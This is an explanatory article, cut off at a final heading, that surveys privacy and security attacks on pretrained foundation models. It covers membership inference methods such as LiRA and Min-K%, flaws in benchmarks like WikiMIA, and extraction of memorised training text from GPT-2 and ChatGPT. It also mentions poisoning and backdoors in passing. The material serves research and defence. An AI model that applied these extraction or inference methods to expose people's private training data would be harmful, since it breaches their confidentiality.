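# Security and privacy risks of pretrained foundation models, and how surveys cover them

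## Pretrained foundation models and what attackers want from them

A foundation model is a machine-learning model that its developers train once, on a very large and varied dataset, and that they or others then adapt to many different tasks. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021) introduced the term, with the language models BERT and GPT-3 and the image-and-text model CLIP as examples. Each is a neural network, a long calculation whose result depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. To train the network, developers feed it data, compute a number that measures its error (the loss), and change the weights slightly to reduce the loss. Foundation models mostly train on data that nobody has labelled by hand. Developers create the training tasks from the data itself, for instance by hiding a word for the network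 to predict.

Much ordinary software contains such models. Google Search, with about four billion users, already used BERT as one of its signals in 2021, according to Bommasani and colleagues. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a 2025 guide by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues from the US standards agency NIST, describes language models as increasingly an integral part of software and internet infrastructure. As of late 2026, more than a billion people use AI.

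### From web page to interface

Building a foundation model starts with collecting data, usually from the public web. OpenAI collected the text for GPT-2, its 2019 language model, from web pages linked on Reddit. Cleaning the pages and removing duplicates left 40GB of text (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020, *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*). For CLIP, OpenAI searched for images whose accompanying text contained one of 500,000 search terms and kept up to 20,000 image-text pairs per term, for a total of 400 million pairs (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021, *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*).

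The next stage is pretraining, the first and largest training run. It starts from random weights and usually lasts weeks to months, according to *New Emerged Security and Privacy of Pre-trained Model* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024). The developer can then publish the weights for anyone to download, as Google did with BERT and OpenAI did with CLIP, or keep them private and let customers send inputs through an interface, as OpenAI did with GPT-3.

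Fine-tuning continues training from the pretrained weights on a smaller dataset chosen for one purpose. It takes very little computation compared with pretraining. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) report in *BERT* that all their task results can be reproduced from the pretrained model in at most an hour on one Google Cloud TPU processor. A developer can also leave the pretrained weights unchanged and train only a small classifier on the model's output, or write an instruction (a prompt) for a large language model. A different organisation may handle each stage. A hospital that adapts a downloaded model inherits the effects of whatever the model's developer did, or failed to do, when choosing the data.

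### Four ways of training

**BERT** is pretrained on two tasks. In the first, a program picks 15% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) at random, and the network predicts each original token from the text on both sides. The program replaces 80% of the picked tokens with a mask marker and 10% with random tokens, and leaves the remaining 10% unchanged. It doesn't mask them all because the marker never appears during fine-tuning, so a network trained to predict only at masked places would then meet unfamiliar inputs. In the second task, the network decides whether one passage really followed another in the source text, as it does in half the examples. The training text was a collection of books (800 million words) and English Wikipedia (2.5 billion words).

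BERT's main output is an embedding for each token, a list of numbers that represents the token in its context. The smaller version of BERT, with 110 million weights, uses 768 numbers per token. A model that turns text, images or graphs into embeddings is called an encoder. A downstream model, which somebody builds on top of a pretrained model for a particular task, takes these embeddings as input.

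**GPT** models read from left to right and predict the next token. At every step the network outputs a probability for each token in its vocabulary, and the probability of a whole text is the product of the steps:

$$\Pr(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}\Pr(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

Suppose a model gives "The" a probability of 0.1 as the first word, "cat" 0.02 after "The", and "slept" 0.05 after "The cat". The three-word text then has probability 0.1 × 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.0001. The loss is the negative logarithm of that product, here about 9.2, and training lowers it across the dataset. To write new text, the model samples a token from its predicted probabilities, adds it to the input and repeats. A 2025 textbook, *Foundations of Large Language Models*, still bases its account of language modelling on this product.

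As Carlini and colleagues point out, a network that met this objective perfectly would have memorised which token follows every opening in the training set. Many researchers nonetheless thought large models were safe from memorisation, because their loss was almost the same on training text as on unseen text. For GPT-2 the gap was roughly 10%. But these losses are averages, and they can be close even when a model has stored a few texts word for word. Carlini and colleagues found hundreds of such texts in GPT-2.

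**Image encoders** such as SimCLR learn by comparison. In the method of Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, a program takes a batch of N images and makes two altered copies of each by random cropping, colour distortion and blurring. The encoder should give similar embeddings to two copies of the same image and dissimilar ones to copies of different images. (The colour distortion is there for a reason: crops of one photograph tend to share their colours, and a network could match them on colour alone.) For a matching pair i and j, the contrastive loss is

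$$\ell_{i,j}=-\log\frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_k)/\tau)}$$

where the sum runs over all the other copies in the batch. Here sim is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The temperature τ sets how sharply differences in similarity count. Each z comes from a small extra network on top of the encoder, which the developer discards after training.

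A batch of two photographs, a dog and a car, gives four copies, two of each. Suppose the first dog copy has similarity 0.9 to the other dog copy, 0.1 to one car copy and 0 to the other. With τ = 0.5, the exponentials are 6.05, 1.22 and 1, the fraction is 6.05/8.27 = 0.73, and the loss is 0.31. An encoder that did not separate dogs from cars would give all three comparisons the same similarity, and the loss would be log 3, or 1.10. Real batches are far larger. With 8,192 images, each matching pair is compared against 16,382 other copies.

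CLIP applies the same idea to images and captions. It has one encoder for each, and for a batch of N pairs, training raises the similarity of the N true pairings and lowers that of the N² − N false ones. At CLIP's batch size of 32,768, that is over a billion false pairings. The trained model can classify images with no further training. The user encodes captions such as "A photo of a dog" and "A photo of a deer" and picks the one whose encoding is closest to the image's. Radford and colleagues matched the accuracy of the original ResNet-50, an earlier classifier, on the ImageNet benchmark without using any of its 1.28 million labelled training images.

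**Graph encoders** take graphs as input, which are sets of nodes connected by edges. The nodes might be atoms in a molecule, connected by chemical bonds, or people in a social network. Nodes can also have attributes, such as the type of atom. A graph neural network computes an embedding for each node by repeatedly combining the node's own numbers with those of its neighbours, then pools the node embeddings into one embedding for the whole graph. Pretraining is useful here because labels are often scarce, since they may require laboratory work.

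*Graph Contrastive Learning with Augmentations* (You, Chen and colleagues, 2020) presents GraphCL, which applies SimCLR's method to graphs. It alters a graph by dropping nodes, adding or removing edges, hiding attributes or keeping only a subgraph. The loss is nearly the one above, but the sum in the denominator leaves out the matching pair, so the loss can be negative. Alterations are harder to choose for graphs than for photographs. Changing edges at random helped on social networks but hurt on some molecule datasets, probably because a molecule with one bond changed may be a different substance.

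### What there is to attack, and with what access

Attackers target a foundation model's training data, its weights, its behaviour and the computing resources it runs on. Computer security classifies threats by the property they violate, and *10 Security and Privacy Problems in Large Foundation Models* (Jia, Liu and Gong, 2021) uses the standard three. Confidentiality protects information from unauthorised access, integrity protects it from unauthorised alteration, and availability means that the intended users can reach the system promptly.

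| Attack | What the attacker does | What it takes | Property broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership inference | Decides whether a given item was in the training data | The item, and queries to the model | Confidentiality |
| Data extraction | Makes the model output training items that it has memorised | Queries | Confidentiality |
| Attribute inference | Works out a sensitive fact about a person, for example from an embedding | The embedding, or queries | Confidentiality |
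| Model theft | Copies the weights or abilities without permission | Queries | Confidentiality |
| Data poisoning | Plants items in the training data to change the model's behaviour | A way to publish where the data collector will look | Integrity |
| Backdoor | Installs hidden behaviour that a chosen signal, the trigger, sets off | Planted data or tampered weights, then an input with the trigger | Integrity |
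| Adversarial example | Alters an input slightly so that the model gets it wrong | Control of the input; the weights help | Integrity |
| Resource depletion | Makes training or answering slower and more expensive | Queries, or planted data | Availability |

These categories are not strict. Jia and colleagues note that poisoning which ruins a model outright also damages availability, since nobody will keep using it. Membership inference is not always hostile, as a photographer may use it to find out whether a company trained on her pictures. Vassilev and colleagues use "privacy" where traditional security taxonomies use "confidentiality", and they include leaks of both the training data and the model itself.

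White-box access means seeing a model's weights, as anyone who downloads BERT can. Attackers with black-box access can only send inputs and read outputs, and how much they learn depends on the interface. The attacker in the work of Carlini and colleagues can obtain the probability of any text, whereas a chat window returns only finished sentences. An interface to an encoder may return whole embeddings. NIST's stricter definition of white-box access also requires knowledge of the training data. By that standard, someone who has downloaded GPT-2 has only "gray-box" access, because OpenAI released the weights but not the training data.

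An attacker who has neither can still do harm. If developers collect training data from the open web, anyone who can publish a web page has a small influence over the model. Bommasani and colleagues give the example of somebody planting hateful text about a particular person or company on a few pages that Reddit links to. An attacker can also publish the weights of a tampered model and wait for others to build on it.

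### Why reuse changes the risk

Every attack in the table has some precedent against ordinary models, but an ordinary model serves one task, so its failure doesn't spread. A foundation model is shared by many applications. Bommasani and colleagues (2021) and Jia and colleagues (2021) both compare it to an operating system and call it a single point of failure. Poisoned pretraining data might affect every application adapted from the model. If the model has memorised a company's private records, every application built on it could expose them. An input crafted to mislead the shared encoder may mislead the classifiers built on it too. Public weights also make the downstream models easier to steal, since a thief who already has the foundation model only needs to work out what fine-tuning changed.

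This matters more the fewer foundation models there are. Bommasani and colleagues observed in 2021 that almost all the best language-processing systems were adapted from one of a few models, such as BERT and its variant RoBERTa.

They also argue that downstream models can inherit strengths as well as faults, and this argument deserves equal weight. A model that resists adversarial examples can keep that resistance when developers adapt it, and one provider serving thousands of applications can spend far more on security than any of them could alone. The shared model is then a "choke point" where a single defence protects every application built on it. Public pretraining can also help privacy, because a hospital that starts from a pretrained model needs fewer patient records to reach useful accuracy. However, the security benefit requires a defence that works, and in 2021 the same researchers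 saw that scale did little to improve resistance to worst-case adversarial inputs.

The inheritance argument concerns only what can happen, because fine-tuning changes the weights and experiments are needed to find out whether a given fault survives. The comparison with operating systems also understates how hard it is to repair a foundation model. An operating-system vendor can send a repair to the machines that run its system. Fine-tuning as Devlin and colleagues do it gives each task its own altered copy of all the weights, so correcting the original doesn't fix the copies already in use, and someone has to fine-tune each of them again. A provider that keeps its model behind an interface can replace it for all its customers at once, but their data then passes through its servers, as it did for businesses that fine-tuned GPT-3, and the provider becomes a single point of trust.

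## Telling whether a text was in the training data

In membership inference, an attacker who already has an item tries to find out whether a model was trained on it. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) introduced the attack against classifiers trained through commercial services such as Google's and Amazon's. One of the paper's datasets held hospital discharge records, where a person's presence in the data is itself sensitive. People now use membership inference to check whether a model was trained on their own work, and researchers use it to check whether test questions got into the training data.

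Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, define success by a game. A referee trains a model on a random sample from a large collection, then tosses a coin to decide whether to give the attacker a random member of the training set or a fresh item from the same collection. The attacker may query the model and draw more items from the collection, and must guess whether the item was in the training set. Because members and non-members come from the same collection, an attacker who ignores the model is right half the time, and doing better requires information from the model. Much of the confusion about membership inference on language models arose because researchers unknowingly drew members and non-members from different collections.

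Attacks usually produce a score, and the attacker flags every item whose score passes some threshold. The true positive rate is the share of members flagged, and the false positive rate is the share of non-members flagged. Loosening the threshold catches more members but also flags more non-members. AUC summarises performance across all thresholds. It is the chance that a random member scores above a random non-member, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

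### From the loss to LiRA

The simplest score is the loss. Training lowers the loss on members, so the attacker flags items with a low loss. But some items are easy for any model and have a low loss even if they were not in the training set. Carlini and colleagues tried the loss attack on an image classifier trained on half of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and it guessed correctly 60% of the time. It was always right that the 1% of images with the highest loss were not in the training set. But of the 1% with the lowest loss, which it flagged as members, only 48% were members, so the attack did no better on these images than random guessing.

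A reference model corrects for easy items. The attacker takes a second model, trained on similar data without the item in question, and compares the two:

$$L(s)=\log p(s;\theta)-\log p(s;\theta_R)$$

Here θ denotes the weights of the attacked model and θ_R those of the reference model. A stock legal phrase is probable under both models, so the difference is near zero. A private letter that is far more probable under the attacked model gets a high score. A correction that takes less compute compares the loss with the size of the text after compression with zlib, an ordinary file-compression program.

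**Min-K%** needs no second model. Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, reasoned that an unfamiliar text usually contains a few words that the model finds very improbable, and that training on the text removes such surprises. Their score is the average log-probability of the least probable k% of tokens:

$$\text{Min-K\%}(x)=\frac{1}{E}\sum_{x_i\in \text{lowest }k\%}\log p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

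where E is the number of tokens in that group. They used k = 20. In a text of ten tokens, then, only the two least probable count. If those have probabilities 0.001 and 0.01, the score is −5.8. If they have probabilities 0.05 and 0.1, it is −2.6, and the text looks more like a member. The method has an obvious weak spot, which *Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models* (2024) points out: unseen text made up of common words contains no surprises either, so Min-K% tends to flag it.

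**LiRA**, the likelihood-ratio attack of Carlini and colleagues, compares how models behave on a given item when it is in their training data and when it is not. It works in five steps.

1. Train many "shadow" models of the same kind as the target on random samples of similar data, so that half of them train on the item and half do not.
2. Record each shadow model's confidence p in the item's correct label, and rescale it as φ(p) = log(p/(1 − p)). Confidences bunch up near 0 and 1, and the rescaled values follow something close to a bell curve.
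3. Fit one bell curve to the values from models trained on the item (mean μ_in, variance σ²_in) and another to the rest (μ_out, σ²_out).
4. Query the target model to get its own value, φ_obs.
5. Compute how much more likely that value is under the "in" curve than under the "out" curve:

$$\Lambda=\frac{\mathcal N(\varphi_{\text{obs}};\ \mu_{\text{in}},\sigma^2_{\text{in}})}{\mathcal N(\varphi_{\text{obs}};\ \mu_{\text{out}},\sigma^2_{\text{out}})}$$

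Suppose the target model is 97% confident about a photograph, which makes φ_obs about 3.5. If shadow models average a φ of 4 when trained with the photograph and 1 when trained without it, both with variance 1, the ratio is about 20, which is strong evidence of membership. For an easier photograph, shadow models might average 3.6 with it and 3.4 without it. The same 97% confidence then gives a ratio of 1, which is no evidence either way, but the loss attack would score both photographs the same.

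LiRA requires training many shadow models, and Carlini and colleagues used 256 for most datasets. A version that needs less computation trains only models without the item, ahead of time, and measures how unusual the target's confidence would be for such a model. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, its true positive rate was at most a fifth lower than the full attack's. At that same rate, the full attack identified 8.4% of CIFAR-10 members, and the loss attack identified none. LiRA identified 1.4% of members on a small GPT-2 trained for 20 passes over a random half of a million-sentence dataset.

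A developer can roughly estimate the risk without running an attack, by dividing a model's loss on test data by its loss on training data. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) found a strong relationship between this ratio and LiRA's success. Pretrained language models have nearly the same loss on both kinds of data, which suggests that they should be hard targets.

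### What a low false positive rate buys

Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting an attack's true positive rate at a very low false positive rate, such as 0.1%, alongside or instead of averages such as accuracy, which can hide whether an attack is useful. For example, an attack that identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses at random about everyone else has the same accuracy as one that is right 50.05% of the time about each person, but only the first is worth running.

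How low it has to be depends on how rare members are among the candidates. If a share π of them are members, the share of flags that are correct (the precision) is

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\pi\,\mathrm{TPR}}{\pi\,\mathrm{TPR}+(1-\pi)\,\mathrm{FPR}}$$

Suppose an attack with a 2% true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate is run on 10,000 candidate texts. If half are members, it flags 100 of the 5,000 members and 50 of the 5,000 non-members, so about 67% of its flags are correct. If only one in a hundred is a member, it flags 2 of the 100 members and 99 of the 9,900 non-members, so about 2% are correct. Published tests almost always use the even split, but searching a large archive for the few documents that a company trained on is much closer to the second case.

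### Clinical notes and an early warning

Mireshghallah, Goyal and colleagues (2022) showed in *Quantifying Privacy Risks of Masked Language Models Using Membership Inference Attacks* that the first membership inference attacks on BERT-type models, which used only the loss, were too weak to support several researchers' conclusion that such models leaked little. They attacked versions of ClinicalBERT trained on 1.2 million health records of 46,520 patients. Because BERT has no simple formula for the probability of a whole text, they hid a random 15% of the tokens, added up the log-probabilities of the hidden tokens, and repeated this with other random choices. They then subtracted the same quantity for a reference model trained on biomedical papers.

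The AUC rose from 0.66 with the loss attack to 0.90 with the reference model. At a 10% false positive rate, the reference attack caught 79.2% of members, compared with 15.6% for the loss attack. A variation in which the training notes began with the patient's name shows why the reference helps so much. The loss attack's AUC fell to 0.56, because names are hard to predict and made members look like non-members. The reference attack's AUC rose to 0.96, because a model that had never trained on the names gave them a far lower probability.

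This was good evidence about models trained on a small, specialised dataset, but weaker evidence about pretraining on the open web, where the data are far larger. The results also contained a warning that few people took up at the time. The loss attack scored 0.66 when the non-members were held-out notes from the same hospital records as the members, and 0.81 when they were notes from a different medical dataset. The model and the members were the same in both tests, so the attack scored higher only because the members and non-members were easier to tell apart.

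### WikiMIA and the blind classifiers

For models pretrained on undisclosed web data, nobody outside the company has a held-out sample from the same collection. Shi and colleagues (2023) therefore built WikiMIA, a benchmark that labels Wikipedia pages by the date of the events they describe. It treats 394 pages about events from before 2017 as members and 394 about events from 2023 onwards as non-members. A model trained between those dates cannot have trained on the newer pages, so the labels are reliable. Min-K% averaged an AUC of 0.72 across five models, compared with 0.67 for the loss.

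But pages about 2023 look different from pages about 2015. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, trained a classifier on only the words in the pages, without querying a language model. At a 5% false positive rate, it identified 94.7% of the members, compared with 43.2% for the best published attack. Just looking for dates in the text identified 52.3%. They found the same fault in all eight datasets they examined, five of which are shown here.

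| Dataset | Members / non-members | Measure | Best attack on a model | Blind method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | Pages from before 2017 / from 2023 on | TPR at 5% FPR | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| BookMIA | Books memorised by GPT-3 / books first published in 2023 or later | AUC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| Preprints, all years | Papers up to the training cutoff / papers from March 2023 | TPR at 1% FPR | 5.9% | 10.6% |
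| Preprints, one month apart | Papers from February 2023 / from March 2023 | TPR at 1% FPR | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| LAION-MI | Captions of training images / captions translated into English | TPR at 1% FPR | 2.5% | 8.9% |

The methods are very simple. For the preprints of all years, Das and colleagues classified a paper as a member of the training data if it cited nothing from 2022 or later. Members and non-members still differed when their dates were only one month apart. Papers from March 2023 were about 25 times as likely as those from February to contain "GPT-4" or a file label from a conference whose deadline fell in March.

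The attacks may still use information from the models, but a good score on these datasets is no evidence that they do. For instance, Shi and colleagues reported that GPT-3 had trained on most of the text in a sample of copyrighted books. They set their threshold by comparing books that the model was known to have memorised with books from 2023, so a book might pass it just because it was old. The test therefore doesn't establish their conclusion, though it may well be true.

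MIMIR, a later benchmark, takes its non-members from a held-out part of the Pile, a public training dataset, and removes those that overlap heavily with the training part. This is much better than using dates, but the removal introduces its own bias. In *CheckMIABench*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) give the example of a rare document with two copies. Deduplication removes one copy if both are in the training part but keeps both if they are in the held-out part, because the program compares held-out texts only with training texts. On some versions of the benchmark, a word-count classifier reaches an AUC of 0.86.

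Researchers still use both datasets. *Gap-K%* (2026) presents a new detection method with results on WikiMIA and MIMIR, as do He, Li and colleagues (2025) in *Towards Label-Only Membership Inference Attack against Pre-trained Large Language Models*. Their attack doesn't need the model's token probabilities, which matters because many commercial interfaces return only text. It estimates each token's probability from how close its meaning is to that of the token the model produced, after calibrating the estimate on an open model. On WikiMIA, its AUC was 0.64, against 0.66 for Min-K% with the real probabilities. The similar scores suggest that the estimate can replace the real probabilities, but they are weak evidence of whether either attack detects membership.

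### Clean tests on pretrained models

CheckMIABench (June 2026) restores the original game by using the order of training. The developers of Pythia, a family of open language models, shuffled the training data, recorded the order and published copies of the models from partway through training. Wang and colleagues took the copies from step 97,000, just before the end of the first pass over the data. They counted text used before that step as members and text first used after it as non-members, so the split between the two groups was random. As expected, word-based classifiers scored between 0.490 and 0.505.

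Six attacks, including loss, zlib and Min-K%, were tested on models of five sizes, from 70 million to 2.8 billion weights. AUC ranged from 0.487 to 0.513, with a standard error of about 0.013, and no attack did significantly better than guessing at any size. However, these attacks take little compute. The tests left out LiRA because it would have required pretraining dozens of reference models, which takes far more.

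Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, pretrained more than 4,000 GPT-2-type models, with 10 million to 1 billion weights, on random halves of a pool of web text. When models were trained for a single pass over the data and each attack used 128 reference models, LiRA did better than guessing at every model size. AUC was highest, at 0.699, for the model with 85 million weights, and was 0.553 for the largest model. It varied irregularly with size, and Hayes and colleagues could not fully explain the pattern.

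The two results are consistent because pretraining leaves a faint trace of individual texts, which attacks that use little compute mostly miss. LiRA requires training the target model many times, and anyone with the compute and knowledge of the data to do that is probably the developer. Even with those resources, LiRA is unreliable. Of the 1,000 texts it ranked as most likely to be in one model's training data, 713 were members, in a pool where half the texts were. If only one text in a hundred were a member and LiRA flagged members and non-members at the same rates as before, only 2% to 3% of the texts it flagged would be members. Its classifications of many individual texts also changed when the researchers changed the random order of training.

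*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, October 2026) extends the clean tests to larger models. It uses OLMo 2, whose entire training data is public, at sizes from 1 to 32 billion weights. A program chose members to match the non-members in vocabulary and, where possible, in quality and date. Word-count classifiers scored within 0.02 of chance on every type of text. Of the 15 attacks that need no labelled examples, the best was zlib, one of the oldest, with an average AUC of 0.68. The researchers ran 14 of the 15 on pretraining text, where the average AUC was 0.55 and the best attack, a calibrated method from *Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models*, reached 0.61.

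Some training data was far easier to detect. The better attacks averaged 0.86 on three sets of curated mathematics problems, which the developers used in later stages of training, and 0.59 on everything else. The subject matter does not explain the gap, because web pages about mathematics were about as hard to detect as other text. Repetition alone does not explain it either, because the web text that occurred most often in the training data was harder to detect than mathematics problems that occurred once or twice. An average over all training data can therefore hide a collection that is much easier to detect than the rest.

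The same researchers also undid the matching to see how a faulty benchmark affects results. On one collection, the loss attack's AUC rose by 0.29 and zlib's fell by 0.31. Subtracting the same amount from every score therefore cannot correct old results, because the fault changes which attack looks best.

### Fine-tuned models, whole documents and datasets

Fine-tuning uses far less data than pretraining and often passes over it several times, so each item has more influence on the final weights. Hayes and colleagues measured the effect of repetition by training one model once on a full dataset and another twice on half of it, keeping the total amount of text the same. The attack's AUC was 0.620 on the first model and 0.744 on the second. The attacker can also use the public model from which fine-tuning started as a nearly ideal reference model.

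Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026), in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, exploit this with one query to each of the two models. They look only at the places where the fine-tuned model's top guess for the next token is wrong, because when it is right, both models usually give the correct token a high probability and comparing them reveals little. Fine-tuning on a text still tends to raise the correct token's probability at the places where the guess is wrong. The score is the total rise in log-probability at those places divided by the total fall.

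On GPT-2 fine-tuned for three passes over encyclopedia text, the attack caught 66.3% of members at a 1% false positive rate. If one candidate in a hundred were a member, about 40% of the texts it flagged would be members, compared with 2% in the earlier example. The catch rate depends heavily on the fine-tuning method. On news articles, the attack caught 82.6% of members when fine-tuning changed all of GPT-2's weights, but 1.5% with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small number of added ones. For the larger Llama-2, the figures were 99.0% and 17.6%, so LoRA does not guarantee protection.

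Whole documents and datasets are easier to detect for a different reason. Weak signals from many excerpts add up. Suppose an attack has an AUC of 0.55 on single excerpts, and its scores for members and non-members follow bell curves of equal width. Members then score 0.18 standard deviations higher on average. Averaging the scores of n independent excerpts multiplies that gap, measured in standard deviations, by √n, so the AUC would be 0.90 with 100 excerpts and 0.99 with 400. Excerpts from one book are not independent, so combining them helps less. When Mireshghallah and colleagues combined all of a patient's notes, AUC rose from 0.90 to 0.99.

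Dataset inference applies this idea to an entire collection. *Membership Inference Attacks on Large-Scale Models* (Wu and Cao, 2025) describes the procedure. The investigator needs the suspected texts and a set of similar texts that were certainly not used in training. They split each set in two and compute many membership scores for every text. They train a classifier on one half of the data to tell suspected texts from unused ones by those scores, then check whether the difference holds on the other half. However, averaging equally magnifies any other difference between the two sets. If the unused texts are slightly newer or less polished, an investigator with a large enough sample will wrongly conclude with confidence that the suspected texts were used in training.

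### Can such a test prove that a model used someone's data?

An author who goes to court has to show a high score on the test and also how often the test would wrongly flag a developer who had not used the work. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that nobody can work out this error rate for a large commercial model. It would require retraining the model many times without the work, and the author has neither the rest of the training data nor the money.

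The usual comparison texts all have flaws. Newer texts differ from older ones, as WikiMIA showed. An author's unpublished drafts share the published work's style and subject, but other sites quote and discuss a published article, and a model trained on those pages may predict the article well without having trained on it. *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (Rezaei and Liu, 2022) reports that attacks that correctly flag a member often flag similar non-members too, and a defendant's lawyer could demonstrate this to a jury.

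Zhang and colleagues do offer a test with a known error rate, for authors who prepare in advance. A news publisher adds a random nine-digit number to each article before posting it. Later, the publisher computes the model's loss on the real number and on the alternatives, and ranks them. If the training data did not depend on the number, the number is just one random pick out of the billion possible ones, and

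$$\mathrm{FPR}\le \frac{k}{|\mathcal X|}$$

where the publisher claims a match if the number ranks among the k lowest losses and |𝒳| is how many numbers were possible. With k = 1,000, the chance of a false accusation is at most one in a million. The bound holds whatever the model is and however its developer trained it. Strictly, a match shows that the number reached the training data, which could have happened through somebody else's copy of the article. Hidden watermarks in the text work on the same principle, and neither helps with anything already published without one.

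For older works, the remaining method is to make the model output a long passage word for word. Zhang and colleagues accept this as proof because they assume it would almost never happen by chance, but that assumption needs to be checked against matched text from outside the training data. Successful membership inference does not mean that a text can be extracted. Hayes and colleagues tried to extract the members among LiRA's 1,000 top-ranked texts, and even the easiest would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success.

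## Recovering training text from language models

In data extraction, an attacker makes a model output its training text. Unlike membership inference, which starts with a text the attacker already has, extraction can reveal text the attacker has never seen. It only works if the model has memorised the text, meaning that its weights encode that particular text. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, calls memorisation a fact about the model and extraction a fact about its outputs. A model can memorise a text and still almost never produce it. People often use "memorisation" and "extraction" interchangeably, which has caused problems in research and in court.

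### Fifty tokens in, fifty tokens out

To measure extraction, researchers usually take 100 tokens from a known training text, give the model the first 50, and check whether it continues with exactly the other 50. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) calls this the most common procedure both in research and in the reports that companies publish with new models. The model picks the most probable token at every step (greedy decoding), so its output is the same every time. Cooper describes 50 tokens, about 37 words, as the accepted minimum because a shorter match may be a common phrase.

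The procedure measures how much training text a model could leak. It isn't quite an attack, since the tester already has the original text. Someone who knows only the opening of a private document can send the same prompt, but then has to judge whether the continuation is real. Membership scores can help with that.

Greedy decoding misses a lot of memorised text. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from *The Great Gatsby*. The greedy continuation from the 13-billion-weight version of Llama 1, an open model from Meta, differed slightly from the book, so the passage was counted as not memorised. But most systems choose tokens partly at random, and when Llama 1 did so, it produced the exact passage with probability 0.1431, or about one time in seven.

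Probabilistic extraction uses that number, written p_z, in place of a yes or no. It is the product of the probabilities that the model gives the 50 correct tokens in turn. A tester with access to the token probabilities can compute it in a single pass over the passage, without generating anything. The number of independent queries needed to see the passage at least once with probability p is then, as Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models*, set out,

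$$n\ \ge\ \frac{\log(1-p)}{\log(1-p_z)}$$

If a model produces a passage with probability 0.01 per query, it takes 69 queries (log 0.5 / log 0.99) to have an even chance of seeing the passage and 299 to have a 95% chance. For a passage of 50 tokens, 0.01 is a very high probability, because the model has to give each correct token a probability of about 0.91 on average. If it gave each one 0.5, the probability of the whole passage would be about 10⁻¹⁵.

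Requiring an exact match also misses copies with a word or a comma changed. In the *Gatsby* example, two slightly different continuations bring the total probability of a near-copy to at least 0.36. Adding up every possible near-copy is impractical, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens gives more than 10¹² ways to change up to two tokens out of 50. Cooper, Lemley and their co-authors therefore keep only the 20 or so most probable partial continuations at each step, and add up the probabilities of those that end up close to the original. This gives a guaranteed minimum for the total probability and takes about as much computation as 20 samples, while a reliable estimate by random sampling can take 100,000. Counting near-copies raised the share of Wikipedia passages extractable from OLMo 2 (32 billion weights) from 1.42% to 2.57%.

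### GPT-2, ChatGPT and clinical BERT

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues extracted training text from GPT-2 without knowing any of it beforehand. They used the model to generate hundreds of thousands of texts, ranked them with membership scores such as the loss, and checked 1,800 of the highest-ranked. Of these, 604 were memorised training text, including names, phone numbers and e-mail addresses of real people. Some of the memorised texts each appeared in only one training document.

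Later studies, which Luo and colleagues summarise, found that extraction increases with model size and with the number of times a text occurs in the training data. Longer prompts also increase extraction. Satvaty, Sharafi and colleagues (2026), in *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?*, tested three open models on 50,000 passages of web text and found that the correct continuation became more probable as the prompt grew from 32 to 64 and 128 tokens. These findings are consistent with the near-chance scores of membership inference on pretraining data, because those scores are averages, while extraction recovers the exceptional texts that a model has memorised.

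Chat models at first looked safer because, after their developers train them further to answer as assistants, they rarely continue a document when given its opening. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, got around this training in ChatGPT and recovered more than 10,000 distinct training texts with about $200 worth of queries. The training had made the memorised text harder to extract but had not removed it.

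Attempts on clinical BERT recovered much less. Lehman, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Does BERT Pretrained on Clinical Notes Reveal Sensitive Data?*, trained BERT on hospital notes filled in with invented patient names and tried to recover which patient had which condition. For example, they gave the model a sentence with a patient's name and a blank where the condition belonged. The model's guesses were no more useful than a list of the most common conditions. One likely reason is that BERT learns to fill gaps, so an attacker has no simple way to make it write out a whole note. Another is that hospital notes seldom put a patient's name next to the diagnosis, so the model has few chances to learn the connection.

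The notes may still have left traces in the model. Lehman and colleagues warned that stronger attacks might succeed, and a year later a membership attack by Mireshghallah and colleagues worked well on similar models. Such an attack detects whether a note was in the training data, which is much easier than recovering its text.

Gap-filling is a less reliable protection in newer models. A diffusion language model learns to fill in masked tokens, as BERT does, but it writes whole texts by starting from masks and filling some of them in each round. It chooses the tokens in a round without knowing the others, so filling one at a time lets each choice build on the previous ones. Luo and colleagues proved that, for a fixed order of filling, filling fewer tokens per round makes an exact copy of a training text more likely, provided that additional correct context never hurts prediction. For example,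 the diffusion model LLaDA reproduced an e-mail address exactly in small steps but got it wrong when it filled all the masks at once. Even so, diffusion models leaked substantially less personal information than left-to-right models in the same test.

### Telling memorisation from good guessing

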